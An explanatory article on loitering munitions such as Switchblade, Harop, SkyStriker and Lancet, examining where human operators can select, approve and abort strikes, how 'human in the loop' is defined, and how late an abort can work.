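# Human authorization and abort control in loitering munitions

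## What is a loitering munition, and at what points can a person control it?

A loitering munition is an uncrewed, armed aircraft that can wait over an area before diving into a target. Its warhead is inside the airframe, so the strike destroys the aircraft too. Small models fit in a soldier's backpack and fly for about fifteen minutes. Large ones weigh more than 100 kg, launch from trucks and stay up for hours. Journalists often call these weapons "suicide drones" or "kamikaze drones".

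Writers disagree about how much a weapon must do by itself to count as a loitering munition. *Loitering Munitions*, a 2017 guide by Dan Gettinger and Arthur Holland Michel for Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone, emphasizes the weapon's ability to wait, because this gives the person doing the targeting time to decide when and what to strike. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) adds sensors that can detect a target while the aircraft hovers over the battlefield. Kelsey Atherton's Brookings article, *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, cites a much narrower definition by the defense analyst Paul Scharre, who reserves the term for weapons that find and attack targets with no person able to intervene. Most aircraft now sold as loitering munitions would not meet Scharre's definition, since they come with a camera and an operator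 watching through it. Manufacturers use the wider sense, which leaves open who picks the target.

The first loitering munitions were designed to attack radars. Drone Wars UK's *Small drones, big problem* recounts that Pentagon planners in the mid-1970s wanted cheap drones that would circle until an air-defense radar switched on and then dive at it, and that West Germany and Israel worked on the same idea in the 1980s. That work led to the Harpy, which the state-owned company Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) unveiled around 1990 with a radar receiver and no camera. IAI showed its successor, the Harop, in 2009, with a camera and a two-way link to an operator. Around 2011 the American company AeroVironment introduced the Switchblade, a weapon of about 2.5 kg for infantry. Russia's ZALA Aero later built the Lancet, which Russian forces fly in Ukraine against armored vehicles and, at least once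 in 2022, a gunboat. Across these four designs, the targets expanded from radars to vehicles and soldiers, while the operator's role in choosing them grew, at least on paper, from its smallest in the Harpy.

### Missiles, drones and the cases in between

A guided missile also crashes into its target, but a loitering munition can spend much longer in the air first. Atherton compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile has about 4.5 minutes and 55 miles between launch and impact, while the Harpy can search for 2.5 hours and cover more than 300 miles. (The Bard guide instead gives two hours for the original Harpy and nine for a 2016 version.) Whoever fires a HARM therefore knows roughly which radar it will hit and when, while whoever launches a Harpy may not. Many loitering munitions also let the operator cancel an attack in mid-flight, which traditional missiles do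 not. Still, the US military classes the Switchblade as a missile, and an operator who sends a loitering munition straight to fixed coordinates is using it much like a cruise missile.

Reusable armed drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper fire missiles and fly home. C4ISRNET (2019) repeated a Twitter user's rule of thumb that an aircraft is a drone if it is supposed to return to base. The rule mostly works, though operators can recover some loitering munitions that find nothing to attack, and the Israeli Spike Firefly can swap its warhead for a second battery and serve as a scout. The two classes differ more clearly in price. Bode and Watts put some Reaper variants at about $32 million and a Switchblade 300, the smaller of two Switchblade loitering munitions, at roughly $50,000.

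An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies through its own camera, often straight into a target. It differs from a loitering munition in who does the flying. Steve Gitlin of AeroVironment said in 2020 that the operator of his company's aircraft only indicates what the camera should look at, and the onboard computer flies there. An FPV pilot steers by hand and can turn the drone away for as long as the video feed lasts. Tracking software on an FPV drone removes much of this difference. The Turkish Kargu-2, which its maker sells as a loitering munition, is also a quadcopter, like many FPV drones, and weighs 7 kg.

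Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia flies as the Geran-2, weighs about 200 kg. Analysts in early 2023 described it as using satellite and inertial navigation to reach coordinates entered before launch, and as unable to hit a moving target. Drone Wars UK treats loitering munitions as one subset of "one-way attack" drones, a larger class that also includes the Shahed. Bode and Watts left the Shahed out of their study, partly because they were unsure how to classify it. They note that it may be able to receive new coordinates in flight, which would make it more like a weapon that an operator directs.

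### The parts that carry control

Four components determine what a person can do once the munition is in the air. The ground control station is usually a rugged laptop or tablet, sometimes a console in a vehicle, ship or aircraft. It shows the munition's position, height, speed and video, and lets the operator plan a route, enter new waypoints or take over the steering. The datalink is the radio or cable connection that carries the video down and the commands up. Jammers can cut it, and on small munitions such as the Switchblade and Kargu-2, so can a hill, because the link needs a line of sight between the station and the munition.

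The seeker is the sensor that finds and follows the target. A daylight or infrared camera gives the operator a picture to judge, but a radio-frequency seeker, which detects radar emissions, does not.

The onboard computer flies the aircraft and may also track or recognize targets, two functions that sales brochures often conflate. Tracking software keeps the munition pointed at an object that a person has already marked, even if the object moves. Recognition software compares sensor data with a target profile, a stored description such as a radar frequency band or the look of a tank, so it can propose a target nobody has marked. In 2017, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute judged most recognition software "rather rudimentary" and reliable mainly for large, well-defined objects such as tanks and radars. An observer on the ground, or someone watching footage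 of a dive, probably can't tell which of the two programs was running.

### One attack, step by step

Using IAI's short published account of a Harop attack, Bode and Watts identify four points at which an operator can intervene.

Before launch, the crew programs the Harop at the ground control station to fly to a holding area. Choosing that area is the first point of control. It limits where the weapon can strike, but how tightly depends on the weapon. A Switchblade 300 has a range of around 10 km and can fly for around a quarter of an hour. A Harop can stay up for six hours, during which civilians may move into an area that was empty at launch. The campaign group Article 36 has argued that a larger area and a longer flight reduce the user's control because the user can predict less.

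After launch, the Harop flies to the holding area by itself and circles there. The second point of control comes during this flight and while it circles, when the operator can change its route or send it somewhere else. The operator then directs it toward a likely target and searches the video. In this mode a person detects the target, though on other munitions software may flag the object first.

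The third point of control is target approval, when the operator inspects the object on the screen, judges whether force is appropriate and orders the attack. It is the most important point morally and legally. What the operator can see, and for how long, varies considerably between systems.

The order starts the terminal phase, which lasts from the start of the attack run to impact. The Harop tracks the target and dives under its own guidance. IAI states that the operator can still abort and then attack again with the same munition. This abort, or wave-off, is the fourth and last point of control.

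Bode and Watts write only that the operator can abort "in principle". The evidence here for all four control points is the manufacturer IAI's description of its own product. A person chooses the area before launch, so losing the datalink does not affect that choice. Changing the route, approving the target from video and aborting all need a working link. If the link breaks, the munition's behavior depends on how its makers programmed it, and IAI's account does not cover that case.

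The term "abort" is also ambiguous. In several places Bode and Watts describe it as covering changes between the detection of a target and the authorization of the strike. An operator who stops at that stage has only withheld approval. The Bard guide uses the term for a stronger power, a command that cancels an attack already in progress and ditches the aircraft harmlessly. The stronger sense is the useful one, because only that kind of command adds a safeguard beyond approval.

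### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three common phrases describe a person's role in this sequence. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has decided it should attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets without approval, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention.

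US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further operator intervention. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the 2023 revision counts such a weapon as autonomous even if its operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person.

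The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human "in the loop", human-supervised weapons with a human "on the loop", and autonomous weapons with a human "out of the loop". These pairings are a convenience, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the 2012 directive. Horowitz (2025), who oversaw the directive's revision at the Pentagon, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop. Governments still dispute the legal definition of an autonomous weapon.

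These labels are hard to apply to loitering munitions. Suppose software draws a box around a vehicle and the operator presses "yes". Bode and Watts, in their summary, describe operators who authorize strikes on "system-designated targets" as in the loop. Yet the scale they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey places approval of a system-identified target on the loop. Under the Pentagon's wording, the answer depends on whether pressing "yes" counts as selecting. The Pentagon's phrase "specific target groups" is also unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* raises the possibility that it covers a drone whose computer vision picks out a particular formation.

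A loitering munition's classification can also depend on the mode it is used in. IAI unveiled the Mini Harpy, a 40 kg munition with both a radar seeker and a camera, in 2019. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) reproduces a trade-press description of its two modes. It can target radar emitters "fully autonomously", while an operator guides it through the camera against targets that don't emit radar signals. By the US definitions, the Mini Harpy is an autonomous weapon system in the anti-radiation mode, where it searches for radar emissions and flies to their source, and a semi-autonomous one in the camera mode. In the anti-radiation mode, people still decide where it searches and which signals count as targets, but nobody has to approve the particular radar it hits.

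### The catalogue of 24 systems

The catalogue that contains the Mini Harpy entry is the main public collection behind Bode and Watts's report. It covers 24 loitering munitions, eight of them Israeli and four American, from companies in ten countries. Watts and Bode chose weapons from established producers and from newer ones such as Turkey and Poland, weapons that had seen combat, and a few that never entered service, such as Britain's cancelled Fire Shadow. Each entry lists the munition's range, sensors and warhead, and separately describes what it can do by itself in an attack, what the operator controls, and how it navigates.

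All 24 systems appear to have some automated navigation. Makers advertise most of them with a human in the loop, and a majority are advertised or otherwise described as having an abort function. At least eight appear to have some target or object recognition software. The 24 are a hand-picked set. By comparison, Gettinger's *Database of One-Way Attack Drones* (Vertical Flight Society, 2023) lists more than 200 systems, though it uses a broader definition and includes some that are not in operation.

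The entries come from brochures, ministry press releases, news reports, earlier catalogues and social media posts. Watts and Bode neither used the weapons nor watched tests, and they call the entries indicative. Some entries have obvious gaps, especially those for the two Taiwanese systems. The catalogue lists Poland's Warmate under anti-personnel weapons, but the report lists it under anti-armor weapons. No source is later than January 2023, so the catalogue misses most of the changes the war in Ukraine has brought since then.

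Manufacturers' incentives are a bigger problem than the gaps. Companies have reason to overstate autonomy to buyers and understate it before the United Nations, and "autonomous" in a brochure often means only that the munition corrects its own course toward a target an operator has chosen. Bode and Watts also want a binding treaty on autonomy in weapons, and they published the report in collaboration with Article 36. That is a reason to read their conclusions about the erosion of control with some care, but it matters less for the entries, which give a source for each claim.

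The biggest obstacle to knowing how people control these weapons in practice is that armies rarely publish the rules under which their operators fire. A munition may contain software that could attack without human approval, but its users may never switch it on. A brochure that describes human approval doesn't show that a crew under fire gave it. Watts and Bode list automated features but write that they "cannot claim to know whether these capabilities have been fielded".

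## How does an operator choose and approve a target?

On most loitering munitions with a camera, the operator approves a target by marking it on a screen. Some designs then require a separate command to arm the weapon. Most published descriptions of this procedure come from the companies that sell the munitions. Soldiers' accounts and strike footage confirm parts of it, mainly that the operator sees live video.

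### Switchblade

Steve Gitlin, then AeroVironment's chief marketing officer, described the sequence for the Switchblade 300 in The War Zone's *We Talk Killer Drones and the Future of Unmanned Warfare*, an interview from July 2020. A soldier stands the launch tube on the ground and fires the munition from a handheld control unit, which then shows live video from the aircraft. The operator searches by pointing the camera, and the onboard computer flies the aircraft to match. On spotting a threat, such as a sniper or someone waiting in ambush, the operator marks it on the screen and arms the munition. The Switchblade then flies itself into the target and detonates.

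Marking a target and arming the munition have different functions. AeroVironment's unarmed scouting drones can also lock on to an object and hold position over it, so a lock only keeps the camera on the object. Gitlin placed the human decision in the arming step, which he said the operator has to carry out.

Once the munition is armed and diving, its tracking software steers it. The operator no longer has to hold a crosshair on a moving vehicle, but still has to judge whether the marked object is what it appears to be and whether anyone else is too close to it. Gitlin said the Switchblade strikes without harming nearby noncombatants, but he gave no test results to support this.

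The operator has little time for that judgment, because the search uses up some of the Switchblade 300's fifteen minutes in the air. In Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine*, Kelsey Atherton compares the operator to someone who launches an anti-aircraft missile and trusts its targeting system. The same article quotes the drone scholar Arthur Holland Michel, who asked whether operators know enough about the situation to decide whether to use force, and whether the controls let them take precautions. AeroVironment's description of the interface doesn't answer either question.

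A separate crew sometimes finds the target for the operator. That crew can fly a Puma, AeroVironment's hand-launched scouting drone, a few thousand feet from the target and zoom in with its better camera. If the crew identifies a threat, Gitlin said, it can pass the location digitally to the Switchblade. Watts and Bode note that AeroVironment sells a "Sensor to Shooter" kit for this purpose, which also sends the scout's live video to the Switchblade operator. The person who recognizes the target may therefore not be the person who arms the weapon. Gitlin added that the operator can also designate a stationary target by its GPS coordinates.

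The larger Switchblade 600, which carries an anti-armor warhead, seems to work the same way. AeroVironment advertises a required arming sequence with a human in the loop, and its promotional footage shows the munition locking on to moving targets. The US Army's account, *Indiana National Guard Soldiers fly Army's latest loitering weapons system* (Lowry, 2026), supports the claim about live video. It reports that soldiers in a week of training could see everything in the munition's view. One infantryman said the antenna reached 40 km. The article does not describe the arming step.

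### Harop and SkyStriker

On the Harop, too, the operator picks the target from live video and the munition makes the dive by itself. IAI's account mentions no separate arming command, though the weapon may well have one. The main practical difference from the Switchblade 300 is time, because a Harop can circle for hours while its operator looks for something to hit. (This describes attacks by camera. Some analysts also credit the Harop with homing in on radars without human intervention.)

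The German army considered using another aircraft to find targets for the Harop. By the end of 2011 it had tested the Harop with the KZO, a Rheinmetall surveillance drone, presumably so that the KZO could search while the Harop waited. Germany didn't buy the combined system.

SkyStriker, a 35 kg munition from the Israeli company Elbit Systems, has the simplest reported method for selecting a target. An Elbit official said in 2017 that choosing a target was "really just dragging and dropping an icon on the screen". An automatic video tracker then locks on to the target, and the munition uses that lock to steer, even if the target moves. Elbit's promotional material shows an operator inspecting the target before the strike.

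Elbit calls SkyStriker "fully autonomous" and says in the same sentence that it strikes "operator-designated targets". These phrases are compatible if "autonomous", as is usual in brochures, refers only to the flight, tracking and dive. Dragging an icon takes a second whether the operator has studied the vehicle for ten minutes or has just noticed it, so the ease of the gesture is little guide to the quality of the decision.

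### Lancet

Russian companies' descriptions of the Lancet are hard to reconcile. ZALA Aero advertises it as able to locate and strike a target autonomously. A spokesperson for Rostec, the Russian state arms conglomerate, said in June 2022 that its optical system helps it "independently ferret out and destroy a target". But Russian sources also describe a live video feed through which an operator inspects the target before a strike. They say the Lancet can be sent to GPS coordinates, piloted by hand, or guided by a "combined technology". This term probably means that the munition flies to an area by itself and the operator then takes over, but the companies' descriptions are vague.

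Who finds the target depends on which of these the crew uses. An operator who sends a Lancet to coordinates must already have the target's location from another source. For howitzers and radars, that source is most likely a reconnaissance drone, because they usually sit too far behind the front line for ground observers to see. According to Chinese media, the WS-43, a Chinese loitering munition, likewise generally attacks targets already found by satellites and other reconnaissance. A Lancet operator with a working video link could also search with the munition's own camera.

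The companies' statements do not specify who approves the strike. It could be the operator, using the video feed, a commander watching the same feed, or a commander who ordered the attack before launch. Either a pilot or the onboard software can fly the final approach. Analysts have concluded from strike footage that the Lancet's targeting software was built mainly for stationary objects. If they are right, the operator had to do more of the targeting against moving vehicles, at least with the versions in use in 2022. Later versions, and the evidence that some Lancets guide their own dives, are part of the dispute over jamming.

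Strike footage is good evidence about targets, but it can't show who found the target or who ordered the attack. The Russian defense ministry released its first video of a Lancet strike in Ukraine in October 2022, and researchers at Oryx, a group that catalogs military losses from photographs and video, used such clips to identify attacks on tanks, artillery, air defenses and radars, with varying accuracy. Captured hardware can show which sensors and processors a munition carries, but not the crew's orders.

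### A picture, a place or a description

The KUB, another ZALA munition, shows how broadly the phrase "human in the loop" can be applied. According to its maker, the KUB attacks coordinates that a person enters by hand, or works from "an image from a target guidance payload". That image could be a picture of one particular object, taken by a camera shortly before the attack. But analysts describe an operator loading stored images of a type of target, such as an American Abrams tank, and the KUB then searching for a target of that type.

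Watts and Bode conclude that both modes point to a human in the loop, because a person either enters the coordinates or authorizes attacks on objects that match a stored profile. For the stored image, that conclusion is reasonable only if the operator confirms each match. If the operator loads a picture of an Abrams and the KUB then dives at whatever resembles it, a person has approved a type of vehicle, but the software has chosen which one to attack. That would probably make the KUB an autonomous weapon system in that mode under the US definitions, although the phrase "specific target groups" leaves some room for argument. Public sources don't establish whether the operator confirms each match.

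"Human in the loop" can refer to three different decisions. An operator who approves a target from a live image, as on the Switchblade, judges a particular object as it looks at that moment. Of the three, this ties approval most closely to the object the munition will hit, but the operator may have only a small picture, one viewing angle and a few minutes of battery life.

Someone who approves a location relies on earlier information. This can be a more careful decision than approving a target on live video, since a targeting officer with an hour and several sources may know more about a howitzer position than a Switchblade operator knows about a truck that has just come into view. But coordinates go out of date. The KUB isn't meant for moving targets, and footage released by the Russian defense ministry shows it attacking M777 howitzers, which stay in place while they fire. If the gun has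 moved and a farmer has parked a tractor in its place, the coordinates still lead to the same spot. A munition with a live camera, such as a Switchblade sent to GPS coordinates, gives its operator a chance to notice the change.

Someone who approves a target description authorizes attacks on anything that matches it within a certain area. The quality of that decision depends on how accurate the software is and what else in the area looks similar. The person never sees the particular vehicle unless the system shows it to them. When the radar receiver on IAI's Mini Harpy detects a signal that fits the description, the munition can point its camera at the source so that the operator can inspect it and decide whether to approve the attack.

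It is also unclear how well the KUB could match a description. Many articles credit it with artificial intelligence that recognizes targets, a claim that Watts and Bode trace to a 2019 ZALA advertisement for separate recognition software. ZALA's fact sheet on that software didn't specify that the KUB used it. Social media images from March 2022 appear to show wreckage of several KUBs in Kyiv, which suggests that Russia used the weapon there but doesn't show how it found its targets.

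### Operator, unit leader or commander

In the US Army, a commander has the authority to approve a strike and can delegate it to a trusted subordinate, though makers write about "the operator" as if the person holding the controls also makes the decision. Alexei Hoffman, a former Army forward observer who later volunteered as a training adviser in Ukraine, described the usual procedure for artillery, which the Army calls clearance of fires, in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A forward observer sees the target and sends a request. A fire support officer checks the request against the plan for friendly troops, and an airspace team confirms that no aircraft is in the way. The commander, or someone with delegated authority, then approves the strike.

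The checks exist because no single person has all the information. A drone's video shows the target but not the neighboring battalion's plans, a helicopter that took off twenty minutes earlier, or a patrol that moved without reporting its position. Likewise, a Switchblade operator might correctly see that a man is armed but not know that he is on the same side.

In the summer of 2023 in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, Hoffman watched a navigator sitting beside a drone pilot find a target for the artillery, check that no friendly troops were nearby, radio a correction and watch the shell land, all in ninety seconds. According to Hoffman, one soldier does all this because targets no longer stop in the open long enough for a request to pass through several people.

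Hoffman argues that US manuals haven't caught up with armed drones. FM 3-09, the Army's main fire support manual, lists the means of delivering lethal fires as artillery, mortars, naval guns and munitions dropped or fired from aircraft. The August 2024 edition mentions armed drones three times but doesn't include them in that list. ATP 3-09.30, the manual for observers, permits an observer to direct artillery through a drone's video, but its four-sentence paragraph on the subject doesn't cover how a commander approves such a mission. Hoffman writes that a commander who wanted to let the soldier watching the video approve strikes would find no qualification to check and no course that produces one. The Army announced a rewrite of its drone manuals in March 2026. Its tactical drone manual, ATP 3-90.51, was still in preparation when Hoffman wrote and could provide some of the missing guidance.

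Hoffman writes about drones in general, but C4ISRNET reported that Army regulations class the Switchblade as a missile. The manuals that govern it could therefore contain rules he doesn't discuss. His broader point about the missing qualification would still apply to the scouting drones that pass it targets.

Project Shrike, software built by Army Futures Command, identifies a target from a drone's video and writes the request for artillery fire. A soldier then accepts or rejects the request on a screen. Soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division have already used the software in training, but Hoffman found no publication that sets out what a soldier must know before accepting a request.

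His remedy is a new qualification, the "unmanned fires observer", for soldiers trained to take a drone sighting through approval. He expects the objection that this would push strike decisions too far down the chain of command, and replies that commanders already delegate them without knowing what the recipient can do. That seems right, but it doesn't show that one person checking the target, friendly troops and the airspace catches as many errors as several people would. His best example is a single impressive fire mission, and he doesn't report how often Ukrainian teams make mistakes.

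Other writers disagree about which unit should control these weapons. The U.S. Army's *Infantry Doctrine Proposal* would run infantry drone sections like mortar sections, with the commander of the maneuvering troops assigning each one its task. That would keep the decision close to the fighting. An article in the Small Wars Journal accepts that small units can watch their targets and may be better placed to confirm that they are attacking lawful combatants. It still argues against giving each rifle company a few armed drones, partly because they would distract busy leaders. Sending each request to a higher headquarters would relieve these leaders, but a Switchblade 300 would use up its fifteen minutes of flight while they waited for an answer.

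### How long operators train

Published figures suggest that learning to use a Switchblade takes one or two weeks. A Ukrainian user interviewed in Haraluzhniy's *About Switchblade 300* (2023) said operator training lasted two weeks, mostly on a simulator, and thought most people could manage in about half that time. The users named in the interview were Ukraine's security service, its special operations forces and its military intelligence agency, whose recruits probably had more experience than ordinary infantry. This is one unnamed person's account, but it roughly fits the week that the Indiana National Guard soldiers spent with the Switchblade 600 in May 2026.

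Less Russian reporting is available. The state news agency RIA Novosti said in 2022 that ZALA's training center had digitized a map of all of Ukraine to train Lancet operators, which suggests that they practice on simulators that reproduce real terrain.

The US Army has begun training full-time drone specialists, a career field it created in February 2026. About 30 were training at a base in Arizona, according to Nieberg (2026), *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*. But the Army is buying cheaper one-way attack drones much faster than it can train people to fly them. According to MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones*, it had fielded 10,000 by September 2026 and was fielding another 30,000, enough for every squad. Colonel Gregory Merkl, who directs the program, said the Army could operate drones at platoon level but still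 had to qualify pilots in the squads.

These figures mostly measure how long it takes to learn to launch and fly. It is harder to find out how much of the training time goes to identifying targets or learning to refuse a strike when the picture is unclear, and a good approval depends more on those skills than on flying. In 2023, Bode and Watts urged governments to publish the level and character of operators' training.

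### Target recognition in the newest Switchblades

AeroVironment's latest models include software that may do some of the searching and identifying. Taylor (2026), in *Loitering munition systems to be supplied to U.S. Army by AeroVironment*, reported a $186 million order that includes the Switchblade 600 Block 2. The company says this version has automatic target recognition to support "target detection and identification". Analysts had already credited the earlier 600 with such software, and AeroVironment had already advertised object recognition for the 300. Block 2 also has new networked radios, which AeroVironment says support "distributed operations" and handoffs. If this lets one crew launch the munition and another take it over, they would need to agree on who approves the target.

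In May 2026 the Army chose another model, the Switchblade 400, for prototype development as a portable anti-tank weapon. *Loitering munition to be developed for U.S. Army by AeroVironment* (Taylor, 2026) repeats the company's description of "aided target recognition" and autonomous functions for detecting, classifying and engaging targets. In military usage, "aided" normally means that the software makes a suggestion and a person decides. The announcement doesn't specify whether "engaging" means only that the munition flies its own dive after approval, as every Switchblade does, or that it can attack without approval.

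AeroVironment's announcements of the two models, as Taylor reports them, don't mention the arming sequence that the company advertised for the original 600. If the sequence remains, a person must still act before the munition strikes. But an operator who used to search the video and identify objects may now be checking for the software's mistakes after it has found an object and labeled it as a tank.

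In 2020, AeroVironment's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, suggested that a future Switchblade could select targets itself while the operator did little more than confirm them, which would take a short burst of communication instead of a constant link. By May 2024 he had gone further, telling Breaking Defense (2024) that the company wanted "end-to-end complete mission autonomy" for weapons operating in swarms, with no need for an operator in the loop. He called that a "holy grail", which suggests that AeroVironment didn't yet have it.

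## How late can an operator call off an attack?

With some loitering munitions, an operator can still call off an attack after approving the target. The published deadlines for an abort range from four to two seconds before impact. These figures come from manufacturers, the trade press and one US Army official, and nobody seems to have published a test of them. They are measured from the moment the operator acts, or later, so they exclude the time it takes to notice that something is wrong.

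### From the command to the next attack

An operator might abort an attack after seeing on screen that a car has pulled up beside the target, or that a supposed mortar crew is a group of farmers. The operator sends a command over the datalink, and the munition leaves its dive and climbs away. William Nichols, who then ran the US Army's program for small loitering munitions, told C4ISRNET in 2015 that Switchblade 300 operators give this command by pulling on the joystick. After aborting, the operator can aim at something else or set off the warhead in the air, which destroys the munition.

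AeroVironment (2020) says operators can re-attack the same target, or choose others, several times in one flight. In practice the battery limits the number of attempts, because climbing away and finding the target again uses up some of the Switchblade 300's fifteen minutes of flight time.

According to Elbit Systems' *Flies Like a UAS, Strikes Like a Missile*, SkyStriker's operator can also order the munition back to loitering if, for example, civilians suddenly appear near the target. The operator can then attack again when conditions allow, or send the munition home to land by parachute. A 2022 Elbit brochure lists recovery as optional, so some customers may not have it.

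Sources disagree about whether a Switchblade can also return for reuse. Gizmodo reported that an operator could cancel a strike and bring the aircraft back. Nichols, who was in a better position to know, said it is not recoverable once launched. The difference could affect an operator's judgment, because one who aborts with a SkyStriker can save the weapon, while one who aborts with a Switchblade has a few minutes to find another target or discard the munition.

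A guided bomb can't break off an attack and try again. Miralles (2015), in *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle*, the patent behind AeroVironment's wave-off feature, explains that the area a bomb can reach shrinks as it falls, until steering can no longer take it clear of the target. He proposes a small aircraft with a motor and enough lift to climb, so that it can leave an attack, go back to searching and attack again on a single battery. A later patent in the same family, with the same title, adds software that keeps an escape route open while the aircraft homes in.

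Miralles also claims an aircraft that breaks off an attack without any command. Its software compares images from the onboard sensor and abandons the attack if the scene changes. The first claim of *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle* (2023), another patent in the family, covers the same idea. A patent doesn't show that a company sells the feature, and in its 2020 announcement AeroVironment described the wave-off only as something the operator does.

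### The published deadlines

Nichols put the deadline for calling off a Switchblade attack at about four seconds before detonation. AeroVironment says only that operators can cancel "within seconds of impact". One claim in Miralles's patent covers an aircraft that can break off its attack if the abort signal reaches it at least two seconds before its closest approach to the target.

Israel Defense's *Elbit Systems Unveils SkyStriker* reported that an operator can abort a SkyStriker attack up to two seconds before impact. Army Technology's *SkyStriker Tactical Loitering Munition, Israel* repeats the figure. Both articles probably rely on Elbit's publicity, so they count as one source.

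IAI gives no deadline for aborting a Harop attack. Janes quotes the company as promising control of the Mini Harpy "up to the last moment, including cessation of attack at any stage". That can't be literally true, because every munition reaches a point after which it can no longer turn away.

The numbers don't all measure the same interval. Nichols counted from the moment the operator pulls the joystick, so his four seconds include the time the command takes to travel over the datalink. Miralles counted from the moment the signal arrives. The SkyStriker claim is most naturally read as counting from the moment the operator gives the order, so it is hard to tell whether the SkyStriker has a later deadline than the Switchblade.

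Public accounts of the Switchblade's extensive testing don't give results for aborts. *Switchblade* (Moncourtois and Hush, 2020), a company history, mentions live-fire tests, a safety confirmation and a 2010 assessment in which the US Army tried the weapon in the field. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Flick of a Switch*, an article promoting its small-business research program, the retired Air Force officer Todd Hanning recalls successful field tests and says testing by the Air Force Research Lab was crucial. Moncourtois and Hush list Hanning as the director of AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 line, so he is not an independent source. Air University's *Army's 1st Cavalry Division Conducts First Switchblade 600 Live Fire Exercise* repeats that operators can wave off a strike in flight. The soldiers in that exercise had learned to set up, arm and program the weapon in a five-day course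 from the manufacturer.

### The last useful moment

A simple sum gives a rough deadline. The operator sees the target slightly late, because the video takes time to arrive. The operator then needs time to decide, the command needs time to travel back, and the munition needs time to pull out of its dive:

last useful moment = video delay + decision time + command delay + pull-out time

Suppose the video and the command each take 0.2 seconds to arrive, the decision takes 1.0 second and the pull-out takes 0.6 seconds. Manufacturers publish none of these values. In the total of 2.0 seconds, a munition flying at 45 m/s, the dash speed AeroVironment gives for the Switchblade 300 (100 mph), covers 90 m. If a child runs into the street when the munition is closer than that, the operator can't stop the attack. At 115 m/s, an assumed speed for a faster munition, the distance is 230 m.

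The fixed 0.6 seconds is too kind to fast munitions, because an aircraft needs more room to turn at higher speed. If a munition diving at speed v and angle θ pulls up with a constant acceleration a, it follows part of a circle and loses a height of (v²/a)(1 − cos θ) before it levels off. Had it stayed in its dive, then T seconds before impact it would have had a height of v × T × sin θ left. Setting the two heights equal gives the latest moment at which it can start to pull up:

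T = (v / a) × tan(θ / 2)

A munition diving at 45 degrees and 45 m/s, with a pull of 3 g (three times the acceleration of gravity), must start to pull up 0.6 seconds before impact, which matches the assumption above. Elbit says its SkyStriker can dive at up to 300 knots (154 m/s). At that speed, it would need 2.2 seconds for the pull-out alone.

| Munition and speed | Distance with a 0.6 s pull-out | Pull-out time at 3 g from a 45° dive | Distance with that pull-out |
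| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switchblade 300, 45 m/s | 90 m | 0.6 s | 90 m |
| Switchblade 600, 51 m/s | 100 m | 0.7 s | 110 m |
| Assumed faster munition, 115 m/s | 230 m | 1.6 s | 350 m |
| SkyStriker at full speed, 154 m/s | 310 m | 2.2 s | 550 m |

The speeds are the makers' figures, apart from the assumed 115 m/s. The angle and the 3 g are guesses, and the calculation assumes constant speed and flat ground with no obstacles. The two-second claim for SkyStriker could still be true for some attacks, because a shallower or slower dive needs less time, as does an airframe that can turn harder. A 30-degree dive at full speed, for example, would need only 1.4 seconds for the pull-out. But the claim probably can't hold for every attack the munition can make, and the articles that repeat it don't mention any conditions.

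One second is also a short time for the decision, though it might be enough for an operator who already has a thumb on the control and is waiting for a reason to stop. American road designers allow a driver 2.5 seconds to notice a hazard and start braking, and braking for an obstacle is arguably simpler than working out whether a figure on a small screen is a civilian. Allowing 2.5 seconds instead of one raises the Switchblade 300's distance from 90 m to about 160 m.

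Nichols's four-second figure implies an even longer distance. The four seconds begin when the operator pulls the joystick, so the total also includes the video delay and the decision time. With the original assumptions, that total is 5.2 seconds, or about 230 m for a Switchblade 300. His figure may include a safety margin, or the aircraft may turn more slowly than the calculation assumes. The Switchblade's warhead also detonates at a preset height, which the operator can change in flight, so the last chance to abort comes somewhat before the munition would have hit the ground.

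Software that breaks off the attack by itself, as in Miralles's patent, would remove the delays from the video, the operator's decision and the command. Only the 0.6-second pull-out would remain, during which the Switchblade 300 would travel 27 m. But the software's judgment would be much cruder than an operator's, because it responds to a change in the image. A civilian, another enemy soldier or a cloud of smoke could cause that change, and the patented method doesn't depend on telling them apart.

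### Below the radio horizon

An abort command is useless if it doesn't arrive. A hill can block the line of sight that the radio link needs, and over long distances so can the curve of the Earth. Over smooth ground, the maximum range in kilometers is about

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ is the height of the antenna and h₂ the height of the munition, both in meters. The factor 4.12 already allows for the atmosphere, which bends radio waves slightly downward and lets them reach a little past the visible horizon.

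An Indiana infantryman said the Switchblade 600's antenna reaches 40 km. With the antenna 2 m above the ground and a target at that distance, the link breaks when the munition drops below about 69 m, or (40/4.12 − √2)², even if nobody is jamming it. A Switchblade 600 in a 45-degree dive passes that height about 1.9 seconds before impact. In a 20-degree dive, it loses the link nearly four seconds before impact, which would shorten the time in which an abort could still work.

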